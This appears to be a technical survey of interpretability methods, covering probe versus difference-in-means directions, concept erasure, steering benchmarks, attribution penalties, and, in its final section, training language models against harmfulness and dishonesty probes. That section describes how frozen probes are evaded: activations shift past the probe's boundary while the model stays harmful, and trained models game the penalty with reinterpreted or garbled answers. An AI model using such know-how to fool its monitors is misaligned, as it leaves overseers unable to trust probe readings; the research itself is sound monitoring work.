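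x₁ = s + n, x₂ = n.

The decoder x₁ − x₂ recovers s exactly. Its weights are (1, −1), so it relies equally on x₁ and x₂, although x₂ contains no information about s. If s is +1 or −1 and the noise averages zero in both cases, the class means are (1, 0) and (−1, 0). Their difference, (2, 0), points along x₁ alone.

Now let x₁ and x₂ be two coordinates of a network's activation, and let n be something else the network keeps track of, such as how formal a text is. Take a text with s = −1 and n = 0.5:

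| Change | x₁ | x₂ | Decoder x₁ − x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | −0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| s really is +1 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| add the difference in means, (2, 0) | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| add the probe's weights, (1, −1) | 0.5 | −0.5 | 1 |

Both pushes flip the decoder's reading. Pushing along the difference in means produces exactly the activation the network would have had if s had been +1. Pushing along the probe's weights produces the activation of a text with s = +1 and n = −0.5, so it also changes the formality.

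How much this matters depends on the later layers. If they only compute x₁ − x₂, both pushes have the same effect on the output, and the probe's push is shorter. But if another part of the network reads formality from x₂, steering with the probe disturbs that part.

A coordinate without any signal can even get the largest weight. In another example from Haufe and colleagues, the class means are (1.5, 0) and (−1.5, 0), and the noise in the two channels is negatively correlated. The optimal linear classifier has weights proportional to (1, 2). Its output has a correlation of 0.92 with the class, compared with 0.83 for x₁ alone and 0.04 for x₂ alone. Multiplying the weights by the noise covariance matrix recovers the right direction:

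(1.02 × 1 − 0.30 × 2, −0.30 × 1 + 0.15 × 2) = (0.42, 0).

The choice of units also affects the decoder's direction, as *Navigating Neural Space* (2022) demonstrates for concept directions in neural networks. If we multiply x₁ by 1,000 in the shared-noise example, the decoder becomes 0.001x₁ − x₂. Its weights now point almost entirely along x₂, while the difference in means still points along x₁.

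Haufe and colleagues compare two users of brain recordings. Someone building an interface for a paralysed patient needs the most accurate readout, so they want the classifier weights. A surgeon deciding where to cut needs to know which tissue produces the signal, and the same weights could lead the surgeon to cut in the wrong place. A developer who steers a model is closer to the surgeon, because both intervene in the system.

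The direction that encodes a concept and the direction that reads it out can be the same. Without structured noise, the smallest weight vector that recovers the signal points along the signal itself, according to *Learning how to explain neural networks* (2017). Researchers can't assume this for a large network, where many properties share the same coordinates. *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence* (2025) instead gives each concept in an image classifier two directions, one for how the network encodes it and one for reading it out.

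The difference in means can pick up other properties that correlate with the concept. Suppose texts with s = +1 are also more formal, so that n averages 0.5 for them and −0.5 for the others. The difference in means becomes (3, 1), and steering along it makes texts more formal, even though x₁ − x₂ still recovers s perfectly. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, reduced this risk by using paired images. To find the direction for "water background" in an image model, they pasted each of 64 birds onto both a land and a water background, so the bird was the same on both sides of the subtraction. The resulting direction worked better at reducing a bird classifier's reliance on the background than the probes they tested.

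### Removing a property to see whether the model uses it

Changing a model's activations along a direction may not affect its output, even if we have estimated the direction perfectly, as with v in the two-number network. Ravichander and colleagues showed in 2021 that probes can detect properties that are irrelevant to a model's task.

Amnesic probing (Elazar et al., 2021) removes a property from a model's activations and checks whether the model gets worse at its task. A drop in accuracy is meant to show that the model was using the property. To remove the property, researchers train a linear probe for it, subtract each activation's component along the probe's direction, and repeat this with new probes.

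In *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) proved that this inference can fail because a probe may rely on features of the main task even when the concept's own features are enough for perfect accuracy. Their proof covers probes that maximise the margin, which is the distance from the decision boundary to the nearest example.

Here is a small version of their argument. Each person has a gender coordinate g and a profession coordinate p, and a classifier predicts profession from the sign of p alone. The six people in the table below have correlated genders and professions. A gender probe that used only g would classify all six correctly with a margin of 1. But a probe that uses g + p also classifies them correctly, and its margin is about 1.41, so training prefers it. Subtracting the component along (1, 1) then replaces p with (p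 − g)/2:

| g | p | p after removal | Profession classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | can't decide |
| 3 | 1 | −1 | wrong |
| 3 | −1 | −2 | right |
| −1 | −1 | 0 | can't decide |
| −3 | −1 | 1 | wrong |
| −3 | 1 | 2 | right |

The classifier got all six right before the removal and gets only two right after it. In amnesic probing, this drop would count as evidence that the classifier had used gender, although it hadn't. Worse, the removal has made the classifier depend on gender, since people with the same profession now get different predictions if their g differs.

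Removing a random direction as a control wouldn't expose the mistake, because in a space with thousands of dimensions a random direction barely overlaps with p. Removing it would do little damage, which would make the drop from removing "gender" look even more meaningful. A better check is to run the procedure on a classifier that is known to ignore the concept. When Kumar and colleagues did this, the removal either lowered the classifier's accuracy or made it use the concept. In their experiments on text and synthetic data, the removal also destroyed more task information as the correlation between task and concept rose, until the classifier did no better than chance.

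### What linear erasure guarantees

Belrose and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, introduced a removal method that doesn't depend on which direction a probe happens to learn. They proved that no linear classifier can predict a concept better than a constant guess if and only if the average activation is the same for every class. "Better" here means a lower expected loss, for any convex loss function. LEACE makes the averages equal while changing the activations as little as possible:

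r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − E[x]).

W rescales the activations so that they vary equally in every direction, P keeps only the part correlated with the concept, and W⁺ undoes the rescaling.

The shared-noise example shows how this differs from simply projecting out a direction, that is, subtracting the component along it:

| Method | (s + n, n) becomes | Is s still linearly readable? |
|---|---|---|
| Project out the probe's direction, (1, −1) | (n + s/2, n + s/2) | yes |
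| Project out the difference in means, (1, 0) | (0, n) | no |
| LEACE | (n, n) | no |

Projecting out the probe's direction removes the difference between the coordinates but leaves half of s in each. Repeating the procedure would remove the direction (1, 1) and everything left, including n. LEACE computes s as x₁ − x₂ and subtracts it from x₁ alone. It measures the concept along the detecting direction and removes it along the direction in which the concept changes the activations.

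The guarantee covers only linear classifiers. Suppose that after erasure a coordinate is +2 or −2 when the concept is present and +1 or −1 when it is absent, with each sign equally likely. The average is zero in both cases, so a linear classifier learns nothing. But the absolute value identifies the concept perfectly, and a network can compute it as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x).

Fel and colleagues observed something like this in DINOv2, an image model. They used LEACE to erase background information at layer 9 during training. A newly fitted linear probe at that layer then had an AUROC of only 0.59, but a non-linear probe stayed above 0.98. Within two layers, linear probes could detect the background again. Because the model could adapt to the erasure during training, it may have strengthened the non-linear code, so the effect could be weaker in a model with fixed weights.

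*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that even when two groups have equal averages, a linear score can still be informative as measured by AUROC, which compares rankings. For example, suppose positive cases score 1 two thirds of the time and −2 otherwise, while negative cases always score 0. Both groups average 0, but a random positive case outscores a random negative one two thirds of the time, so the AUROC is 0.67.

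An unchanged output after linear erasure is weak evidence that a model ignores a concept, because later layers may recover the concept. Belrose and colleagues address part of this problem with concept scrubbing, which applies LEACE at every layer. This removes linearly readable copies that later layers recover, but the model may still use non-linear ones.

### Detection and steering on the same concepts

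These examples show that the directions that detect and control a concept can differ, but not how often this matters in language models. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) measured detection and control for the same concepts. It tested two layers in each of two sizes of Gemma-2, using 500 concepts per layer from the descriptions of published SAE features. Methods that needed training data got 144 examples per concept, half of them with the concept.

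In the detection test, a method has to tell passages that contain the concept from passages that don't, some of which use a related word in a different sense. In the steering test, the model answers ordinary instructions while the researchers push its activations towards the concept. A language model then gives each answer three scores of 0, 1 or 2, for how well it includes the concept, how well it relates to the instruction and how fluent it is. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so an answer that gets 0 for fluency gets 0 overall, however well it includes the concept. For each concept, Wu and colleagues tried 14 steering strengths, picked the one that scored best on five instructions and evaluated it on five others.

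| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| SAE feature, chosen by its description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature, chosen by its detection score | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| LoRA fine-tuning | not tested | 0.615 |
| LoReFT fine-tuning | not tested | 0.741 |

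LoRA trains a small set of added weights, while LoReFT trains a small change to the activations. In the detection test, prompting means asking a language model whether the concept is present, and in the steering test it means telling Gemma to include the concept.

The linear probe and the difference in means were statistically indistinguishable at detection, but the difference in means scored more than twice as high at steering. SAE features chosen by their descriptions were far worse than the probe at detection but better at steering. Choosing the features by their detection scores instead raised their AUROC from 0.695 to 0.917 but slightly lowered their steering score. The probe steered worse than every other method in the table, but a researcher choosing a steering method by detection accuracy would have had no good reason to avoid it.

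The detection scores may be somewhat inflated. GPT-4o-mini wrote the passages with the concept, while Gemma wrote most of those without it, so a classifier could partly rely on differences between the two models' writing. A classifier that only counted words reached 0.914. The difference in style could also contaminate the difference in means, as formality did above. GPT-4o-mini also wrote the passages that use a word in another sense, which reduces this problem in the detection test, but those passages weren't in the training data.

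ReFT-r1 shows that one direction can both detect a concept and control it. Wu and colleagues trained a single vector to detect the concept and, when added to the activations, to make answers containing the concept more likely. It detected about as well as the probe and steered more than five times as well. Its steering came close to prompting on the smaller Gemma model but was well behind on the larger one. So the probe steered poorly because it wasn't trained to change the output, not because it used only one direction per concept.

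Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, build a link between detecting and controlling a concept into their language model, Steerling-8B. Named concepts feed directly into the scores for the next token, so each score is an exact sum of contributions from the concepts and a remainder. Raising a concept's contribution therefore has a known immediate effect on the scores. But removing a named concept may not remove all the model's information about it, because some may be in the remainder.

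### Features that respond and features that produce

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov argued in 2025 that SAEs are good for steering if researchers select the right features. They distinguish features that respond to a concept in the input from features that produce it in the output. For example, a feature might be active on the words "Golden Gate" and make "Bridge" more likely as the next word. Someone who names it after the activating text will call it a "Golden Gate" feature, but strengthening it may just make the model write "Bridge". Most automatic descriptions are based on the activating text, which could explain why many SAE features in AxBench steered poorly. Wu and colleagues, who created AxBench, also partly blame the descriptions, which are often about individual words and miss broader ideas.

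Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, tested whether better labels would help. They used posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites where users tag posts by topic, such as "baseball". They matched each SAE feature to the tag that best fitted how often the feature was active in a post. They then dropped features with a low "output score", Arad, Mueller and Belinkov's estimate of how well a feature steers, and kept the 50 best matches from each site. On several sites, the selected features steered about as well as LoRA had in AxBench, but worse than prompting.

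This comparison favours SAEs. The LoRA score comes from AxBench's original concepts, whereas Jørgensen and Hansen's features were the best matches to popular topics. Prompting also scored higher on these topics than on the original concepts, which suggests that the topics were easier. A fairer test would train LoRA on the same tags. Still, the result weakens the general conclusion that SAE features steer poorly, because it shows that their low scores are partly due to how the features were chosen and labelled.

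The two kinds of feature also overlap. Leaving out the output score made only a modest difference, so features chosen only because they responded to a topic could often produce it. This may be because a text about baseball usually stays about baseball, so a feature that tracks the topic also helps predict the next words. A single word is less likely to recur, so a feature that detects it is less likely to predict it as well. If this is right, detection should predict steering better for broad topics than for particular words. Researchers could check this by running both tests on each kind of concept.

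### What a steering test should include

To compare directions fairly, they must all have the same length. If a difference in means has length 8 and a probe's weight vector has length 0.5, multiplying each by a strength of 4 adds a vector of length 32 in the first case and 2 in the second. Wu and colleagues avoid this by rescaling the directions to length 1 before choosing a strength.

The test also needs random directions of equal size as a control, because any large enough change to the activations will change what a model writes. AxBench's main comparison has no such control, so we can't tell how much of the probe's score of 0.098 comes from its direction. Random directions may be too easy to beat, since many of them point where activations hardly vary. A harder control is to shuffle the labels, compute a difference in means from the shuffled groups and rescale it to the same length. This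 gives a direction along which real activations differ, but which has no systematic connection with the concept.

Researchers should report results over a range of steering strengths. In AxBench, stronger steering always made the answers less relevant to the instructions. In earlier layers, steering too strongly also made the concept less prominent. Testing a single strength could therefore make a good direction look useless or hide how much it reduces relevance. Comparing how much of the concept each method produces at the same level of relevance is more informative, and ReFT-r1 beat the other steering methods at every level. Researchers should also use the steering test to choose the best layer. On the larger Gemma, the steering score for the difference in means fell from 0.322 at layer 20 to 0.158 at layer 31, while the detection AUROC fell only from 0.955 to 0.921.

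Steering can make a model's answers wrong while leaving them fluent and relevant. For example, a model steered towards baseball might answer "What is 17 times 6?" with a sentence about a batter who scored 112 runs, when the correct answer is 102. A steering test should therefore also compare the model's accuracy with and without steering on tasks unrelated to the concept, such as arithmetic and factual questions. Jørgensen and Hansen describe feature steering as "controlled damage" and consider it less useful in production than in research, where it can show whether a feature's label is right.

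Finally, averages can hide large differences between inputs. Tan and colleagues found in 2024 that the same steering vector can work well on some inputs and poorly on others. Suppose a vector meant to encourage refusals raises the logit for refusing by 3 on 70 of 100 harmful prompts and lowers it by 2 on the other 30. The average change is +1.5, even though the model has become more likely to comply with 30 harmful requests. AxBench can rank methods across hundreds of concepts, but its five evaluation instructions per concept are too few to show how reliable any one vector is. To measure reliability, a developer needs to test many prompts of the kind the model will receive, and should report the share that move in the wrong direction along with the average.

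## Can a model be corrected through its attributions?

A developer who wants a more lasting correction than steering can retrain the model, using an attribution map to help decide what to train against. Suppose a skin cancer classifier has learned to treat lesions next to a coloured patch as harmless, because only harmless lesions in the training photographs had patches. If the attribution map highlights the patch, the developer can mark the patches as irrelevant, add a penalty on attribution to the marked pixels and train again. She hopes that once attribution to the patches is low, the model will no longer rely on them.

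### A penalty on gradients

Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, proposed the loss that most later work builds on:

L = −Σₙ Σₖ yₙₖ log pₙₖ + λ₁ Σₙ Σ_d (A_nd · ∂/∂x_nd Σₖ log pₙₖ)² + λ₂ Σᵢ θᵢ²

- The first term is the ordinary prediction loss. yₙₖ is 1 if k is the right class for example n and 0 otherwise, and pₙₖ is the model's probability for that class.
- The second term penalises attribution to irrelevant features. A_nd is 1 if someone has marked feature d of example n as irrelevant, and 0 otherwise, so only gradients inside the marked area count.
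- The third term discourages large weights θ, as is common in training.

The number λ₁ sets the balance between right answers and right reasons. Ross and colleagues recommend raising it until the first two terms are about the same size. Choosing it by validation accuracy could backfire, because a model that uses the misleading cue will score well if the validation data contain it too.

They penalised the gradient of log probabilities because it worked best in practice, and the two-class case suggests why. If p is the probability of one class and z is its logit, the gradient of p is p(1 − p) times the gradient of z, so a model could lower a penalty on it just by becoming more confident. The gradient of log p + log(1 − p) is (1 − 2p) times the gradient of z. The factor 1 − 2p stays large in magnitude when the model is confident, but it is zero at p = 0.5, so the loss hardly penalises reliance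 on the cue when p is near 0.5.

In the best-known experiment, Ross and colleagues added a small grey square to a corner of each MNIST digit. The shade of the square matched the digit in the training images but was random in the test images. A network trained without the penalty classified 55% of the test images correctly. With the penalty applied to the squares, it classified about 96% correctly, the same as when the network was used on ordinary MNIST.

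They also combined measurements of iris flowers and tumours into one dataset, so that a network could use either to predict the label. Removing the iris measurements from the test data lowered accuracy from 92% to 81%. After training with a penalty on those measurements, accuracy was almost the same with and without them.

These results are good evidence because Ross and colleagues changed the cue in the test data rather than only looking at new maps. But they knew exactly which inputs contained the cue, and the networks could easily learn another rule.

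### Better maps and better predictions

Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019), in *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, tested whether maps and predictions improve together when the task is harder. They used three datasets:

- artificial images with one or two crosses, where the position of a small box gave away the answer in training and the wrong answer in testing;
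- chest X-rays from two imaging centres, for detecting an enlarged heart, with 90% of the sick patients coming from one centre in training and from the other in testing;
- chest X-rays taken from two directions, for detecting pneumonia, with the same kind of reversal between directions.

For the heart X-rays, the mask was a circle that excluded the edges of the image. For pneumonia, it consisted of the boxes that mark the affected areas.

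Besides Ross's penalty, they tested GradMask, which penalises the gradient of the difference between the two logits. ActDiff shuffles the pixels outside the mask and penalises any difference between the activations for the shuffled and original images, without using attributions. As a control, they trained a network on shuffled images alone.

They scored each map by taking as many of its top-ranked pixels as the mask contained, then dividing the overlap between these pixels and the mask by their union. The table gives averages over ten training runs for maps of plain gradients.

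| Training | Heart, AUROC | Heart, map overlap | Pneumonia, AUROC | Pneumonia, map overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Ross's penalty | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.21 | 0.11 |
| GradMask | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.49 | 0.17 |
| ActDiff | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.08 |
| Shuffled images only | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.07 |

On the artificial images, runs with better maps also made better predictions. This relationship did not hold on the X-rays. ActDiff improved pneumonia detection the most, but its maps got slightly worse. GradMask produced the best pneumonia maps, yet its predictions were no better than guessing.

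An AUROC of 0.49 is still an improvement here. If the healthy patients showed the opposite pattern to the sick ones, a model that looked only at the direction of the X-ray would score 0.10 on the reversed test data. GradMask therefore seems to have reduced the reliance on direction without producing a useful pneumonia detector. Ross's penalty had almost no effect on this task. In the two-class case, it penalises GradMask's gradient multiplied by (1 − 2p), so it is weak when predictions are uncertain, which may partly explain the result.

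Overlap between an attribution map and a mask is also an imperfect measure of whether a model has stopped using a cue. If two scanners produce different contrast, the difference affects the lungs as well as the shoulders, so a model can use it while its map stays inside the mask. Viviano and colleagues acknowledge that their methods can't rule out misleading cues inside the mask. They also tuned every method on validation data in which the correlation was already reversed, and a developer may not have such data.

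### A flat gradient can hide a large effect

A network can lower the penalty and still depend on a cue, even when the cue lies entirely within the marked pixels. When a function saturates, its gradient can fail to reflect the effect of a large change, as also happens in attribution patching.

Let a cue c be −1 in half of the training images and +1 in the rest, and suppose it adds

g(c) = 2 tanh(kc)

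to the logit. The function tanh rises steeply around zero and then levels off, and k sets how steep the rise is.

| k | Gradient at c = −1 or +1 | Squared gradient | Change in logit from c = −1 to c = +1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.84 | 0.71 | 3.05 |
| 2 | 0.28 | 0.080 | 3.86 |
| 5 | 0.0018 | 0.0000033 | 4.00 |

As k rises, the penalty almost disappears while the cue's effect grows. At k = 5, changing the cue from −1 to +1 multiplies the odds of the predicted class by about 55, but a gradient map shows almost nothing at either value. The function is steep around c = 0, where there are no training images and so no penalty.

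In *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations*, Heo, Piratla and colleagues (2023) found the same problem in a small trained network with one relevant and one irrelevant input. With the gradient penalty, the decision boundary didn't depend on the irrelevant input close to each training point, but it curved between the points. They also proved, for a type of regression that fits smooth functions to data, that a zero gradient at every training point doesn't prevent this unless the function is very smooth.

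The third term in Ross's loss can help because it discourages the large weights needed for a steep rise. But it applies to every weight, so making it stronger can also weaken the network's response to useful features. In one of Heo and colleagues' experiments, the gradient penalty reduced the median gradient on the irrelevant half of the image to 0.0023. This was still about a quarter of the gradient on the relevant half, because the penalty had shrunk both gradients. A map can therefore show little attribution over the cue partly because the gradient is small everywhere.

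### Penalising larger changes

Some methods replace the gradient with an attribution that accounts for larger changes in the input. *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors* (2019) uses expected gradients, which averages integrated gradients over many reference inputs. In the example above, integrated gradients from c = −1 to c = +1 would assign the cue its full effect of 4. *Interpretations are useful* (2019) introduced CDEP, which penalises scores for groups of features and can include interactions between features.

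Heo and colleagues instead trained networks to give the right answer even when the marked pixels change, searching within a set range for the most harmful changes. They compared this method with attribution penalties on digits paired with a misleading image, plant leaves photographed against a revealing background, and skin lesions with coloured patches. The table shows each model's accuracy, in percent, on the group of test images it classified worst.

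| Training | Digits | Leaves | Skin lesions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 10.5 | 54.8 | 55.9 |
| Ross's penalty | 46.2 | 68.2 | 60.2 |
| CDEP | 10.0 | 54.2 | 60.9 |
| Harmful changes to marked pixels | 51.4 | 78.5 | 64.4 |
| Harmful changes and Ross's penalty | 95.8 | 76.7 | 67.5 |

CDEP may have performed poorly because these experiments differed from its original ones, including in the network used for the skin images. Combining two methods probably helped so much on the digits because a large part of each image was misleading. When many pixels carry the same cue, random changes to them tend to cancel out, and finding the worst change is hard.

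Ross's penalty raised accuracy on harmless lesions without a patch from 55.9% to 67.1%, but lowered accuracy on cancers from 79.6% to 63.2%. The worst-group score doesn't show this drop, and a developer who checked only whether the model still used the patch would also have missed it.

Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla (2025), in *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution*, kept the gradient penalty but applied it to the largest gradient in a region around each training input. In the tanh example with k = 5, the gradient is at most 0.005 within 0.1 of each input, but it is 10 at c = 0, which is a distance of 1 away. To include the large gradient, the region therefore has to be about as wide as the cue's natural variation.

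On the plant leaves, their most effective version reached 82.3% accuracy on the worst group, compared with 64.8% for Ross's penalty. They also planted a misleading cue in film reviews and trained a language model to classify the reviews. Worst-group accuracy was 0.1% without correction, 64.7% with Ross's penalty and 83.0% with their method. But the last two figures had standard deviations of about 20 and 12 points across runs, so the size of the advantage on text is uncertain.

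### Human explanations as training targets

Annotators can also mark what a model should use, rather than what it should ignore. In *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions*, Ferreira, Titov and Aziz (2024) trained film-review classifiers so that their attributions would match the words people had highlighted as reasons for the label. When they trained the top layer's attention map to match, its AUROC for picking out those words rose from 0.356 to 0.786. Scores for other attribution methods changed little or not at all (for example, gradient × input went from 0.507 to 0.506).

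Attention in the top layer is easy to change without changing what the classifier relies on, because lower layers have already moved information between words. The top layer can attend to the highlighted words and still use information from the rest of the review, which those words' activations also contain. Average performance on unfamiliar reviews improved, but Ferreira and colleagues found no good evidence that greater reliance on the highlighted words caused the improvement.

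Targeting a method that combines attention across layers, and forcing its explanation loss to stay low, changed several attribution maps at once. But the classifier's F1 score, a measure of accuracy, fell from 94.4 to 91.1 on familiar reviews and from 91.2 to 89.2 on one unfamiliar set. The highlighted words may not contain everything a good classifier needs.

*A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA* (Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan, 2020) reports a negative control on models that answer questions about images. These models often guess from the wording of the question, so the researchers tested them on data whose common answers differed from those in training. One method, HINT, trains the model so that its sensitivity to image regions matches where people looked.

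| Regions used by HINT | Test accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 40.1 |
| Regions people considered important | 48.2 |
| Regions people considered unimportant | 48.0 |
| Random regions | 48.1 |

Random regions worked as well as human-chosen ones, so better use of the image can't explain the gain. Shrestha and colleagues argue that the extra training made the models forget the common answers from the training data. A simple penalty that pushed all answer scores towards zero raised accuracy by a similar amount.

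The same control would be useful for newer methods. *From Attribution to Action* (2025) trains an image classifier together with a second network that produces the masks, and reports better accuracy and explanations on unfamiliar kinds of images. *Explanation-Guided Adversarial Training for Robust and Interpretable Models* (2026) found that replacing GradCAM with SmoothGrad in its training method raised accuracy on three unfamiliar photo collections by 2.4 to 5.5 points. But higher accuracy on unfamiliar images doesn't show which cue a model has stopped using.

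Results on language models are mixed. *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* (2025) trained four models to attend to words that people had highlighted. Average performance improved on 6 to 8 of 14 tasks, depending on the model. Predictions didn't become more consistent between random seeds.

### Changing the cue in held-out data

A developer should test a correction by changing the cue itself in data she hasn't used for training and measuring the model's output. She can add the coloured patch to some photographs of lesions, remove it from others and compare the model's predictions before and after each change. Suppose adding the patch lowers the average predicted probability of cancer by 0.30 in the original model and by 0.28 in the retrained one. The retrained model still relies on the patch, even if the attribution map no longer highlights it.

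She should also run this test before retraining, because the original map may have missed the real cue, as maps often did in the planted-trigger tests by Casper and colleagues.

The altered images should look as natural as possible, or the model may fail because the images are unfamiliar, as with the blanked-out pixels in deletion tests. Heo and colleagues tested their leaf classifiers by replacing the background with a single colour, the average across the training images. Swapping backgrounds between healthy and infected leaves would produce images closer to ordinary photographs. For text, *ER-Test* (2022) includes contrast sets, which use small edits to check whether a model's answers change when they should.

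Adding a patch of another colour would show whether the model reacts to this cue or to any patch. The developer should also retrain a copy of the model with the penalty applied to random regions, to see how much of the improvement comes from the chosen mask. Reporting accuracy on unaltered data separately for each class would reveal a loss like the one on cancers.

Some cues are hard to alter. For example, nobody can reliably edit an X-ray to look as if another hospital took it. The developer could instead look for patients scanned at both hospitals, or build a test set with the correlation reversed, as Viviano and colleagues did. The corrected map can't replace these tests, because the penalty trained the model to produce a clean map whether or not it still used the cue.

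## Does a probe still measure the same thing after a model is trained on its output?

Training can lower an attribution penalty without making a model stop relying on a cue, and a penalty based on a probe has the same weakness. Developers may still want to train on probes, because a probe may detect faults that are hard to see in a model's output, such as a lie that reads just like an honest answer. But if training makes the probe unreliable, developers lose a way to check whether the model lies.

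### Two probes on the two-number network

Suppose that in the two-number network, s = +1 means that a request is harmful, and a positive output means that the network complies. The network stores s in both u and v, and its output is 2u. A developer has a probe that flags a request as harmful when v is above 0. She adds the penalty max(0, 1 + v) to the training loss, which is zero only if v is −1 or lower. Harmless requests already meet this condition. For harmful requests, training changes the network like this:

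| Stage | u | v | Output | Penalty from a probe on v | Penalty from a probe on u |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| After training against the frozen probe on v | 1 | −1 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| After training against a refitted probe, which reads u | −1 | −1 | −2 | 0 | 0 |

While the probe on v stays frozen, training lowers v to −1. This removes the penalty, but the network still complies. Because v is now −1 for every request, a probe refitted to the new activations has to read u. Training against the refitted probe lowers u, which changes the output because the network computes its output from u.

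By the last row, u and v no longer vary between requests, so no probe could distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. In experiments on language models, however, new probes could usually still detect the property after training. One reason is that training can lower a probe's score without erasing the property. For instance, it could subtract 2 from v on every request, making v −1 for harmful requests and −3 for harmless ones. The frozen probe, which flags scores above 0, would then flag nothing. Its AUROC would still be 1, because it would score every harmful request above every harmless one, so a developer who checked only the AUROC wouldn't notice the failure.

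### Frozen and updated probes in language models

*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) compares frozen probes with probes that the researchers kept updating during training. They trained two models to be less harmful: Mistral 7B, which had never learned to refuse, and a version of Llama 3 8B with its refusals removed. They trained a third, Qwen3-14B, to be more honest. The loss was

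L = (1/|T|) Σₜ Σₖ max(0, 1 + zₖ(hₜ)) + β · KL(p_base ‖ p_θ).

- In the probe term, T is the set of tokens that the current model has just written in response to training prompts, hₜ is the activation at token t, and zₖ is the score from probe k. Positive scores indicate harm or dishonesty. With one probe, a token that scores 0.5 costs 1.5, and a token that scores −1 or less costs nothing.
- The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the trained model's next-token probabilities have moved from the original model's, here on answers to ordinary harmless prompts. If the original model gave two possible tokens probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, and the trained model gives them 0.6 and 0.4, the divergence is about 0.09. The weight β was 4 for Llama and 16 for the other two models.

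The KL term limits changes to the model's output but not to its activations. In the two-number network, lowering v leaves the output the same, so a KL term would not discourage it.

Some runs used a single linear probe, and others used a group of probes that flagged a token if any of them did. The probes stayed fixed in the frozen runs, while in the updated runs the researchers trained them a little further after every change to the model, using the same labelled examples but the current model's activations. For harmfulness, the examples were 750 harmful and 750 harmless completions from a public dataset.

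With frozen probes, the probe term fell to zero, but average harmfulness stayed above 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1 for both models and every type of probe. The activations for harmful and harmless completions had moved together across the frozen probe's boundary. With updated probes, harmfulness fell substantially, while scores on general benchmarks stayed close to their original values. Fitting completely new probes after each step worked about as well as updating the old ones.

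Updating the probe probably works because refitting moves its boundary along with the activations. In the example where v becomes −1 or −3, a refitted probe would flag anything above −2, and the penalty would return. The model can lower the penalty more lastingly by writing harmless text. If it answers a harmful request with a cooking recipe, its activations resemble those for other harmless text. But the penalty applies to the model's own completions, while the researchers refitted the probes on completions from the dataset. The model can still represent harm when it reads a harmful text, which may be another reason why probes can still detect the property.

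The researchers measured honesty with MASK, a benchmark that checks whether a model under pressure contradicts what it has said it believes. The share of honest answers rose from 0.47 to 0.63 with a single linear probe, 0.70 with a group of non-linear probes and 0.75 with a group of linear ones. These scores come from 100 prompts, so each has a standard error of about 0.05. They also chose the best version of each model by its MASK score, which may have inflated the gains a little.

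Before training, single probes and groups of probes distinguished harmful from harmless activations about equally well, but training against groups usually gave better results. Detection accuracy was a poor predictor of which detector would be most useful for changing the model, as it was for steering in AxBench.

A simpler alternative to probe training is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of responses to make the preferred one more likely and the rejected one less likely. An experiment on Mistral compared the two methods using the same pairs of harmful and harmless completions. When data were scarce, probe training reduced harmfulness more than DPO for the same loss of general ability. With 5,000 pairs, the two methods did about equally well.

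### What the models wrote instead

The harmfulness penalty doesn't specify what a good answer looks like. The trained models explicitly refused at most 1% of harmful requests. They often reinterpreted the request instead. For example, a prompt asking how to make a bomb produced a recipe for chicken fajitas, with "bomb" taken to mean delicious. Other answers seemed to comply but contained nothing usable. A large share, especially from Mistral, were disrupted text, such as endless repetition.

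Broken text counts as a success on a scale that measures only how much an answer helps with a harmful request. The general benchmarks wouldn't reveal the problem either, because they contain ordinary questions, and the KL term preserves the model's behaviour on ordinary prompts. The researchers found it by sorting the answers into categories.

The honesty training had no such side effect. When prompted for an article proving that *Tyrannosaurus rex* never existed, the original Qwen wrote it, while the trained version answered coherently that the physical evidence for the animal is overwhelming.

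### Can a new probe still find the property?

After training, the researchers fitted new linear probes and tested them on 250 unseen examples of each class from the same dataset. The table shows the AUROC at the best layer.

| Training | Mistral, harmfulness | Llama, harmfulness | Qwen, dishonesty |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.99 |
| One frozen probe | 0.88 | 0.90 | not given |
| Group of frozen probes | 0.85 | 0.87 | not given |
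| One updated probe | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| Group of updated probes | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.99 |

Frozen-probe training left the models harmful and updated-probe training didn't, but harmfulness was about equally readable after both. A high AUROC from a refitted probe therefore shows that the model still represents the property, but doesn't show whether its behaviour has improved.

A probe can also lose accuracy on other kinds of data while still doing well on data like its training examples, so the researchers tried other datasets, including one they hadn't used for training or evaluation. The AUROC never fell by more than 0.06. But the probes were weakest on MASK, the benchmark that showed the honesty gains. Their AUROC there was already only 0.73 for the original Qwen, and it was 0.72 or 0.69 after training.

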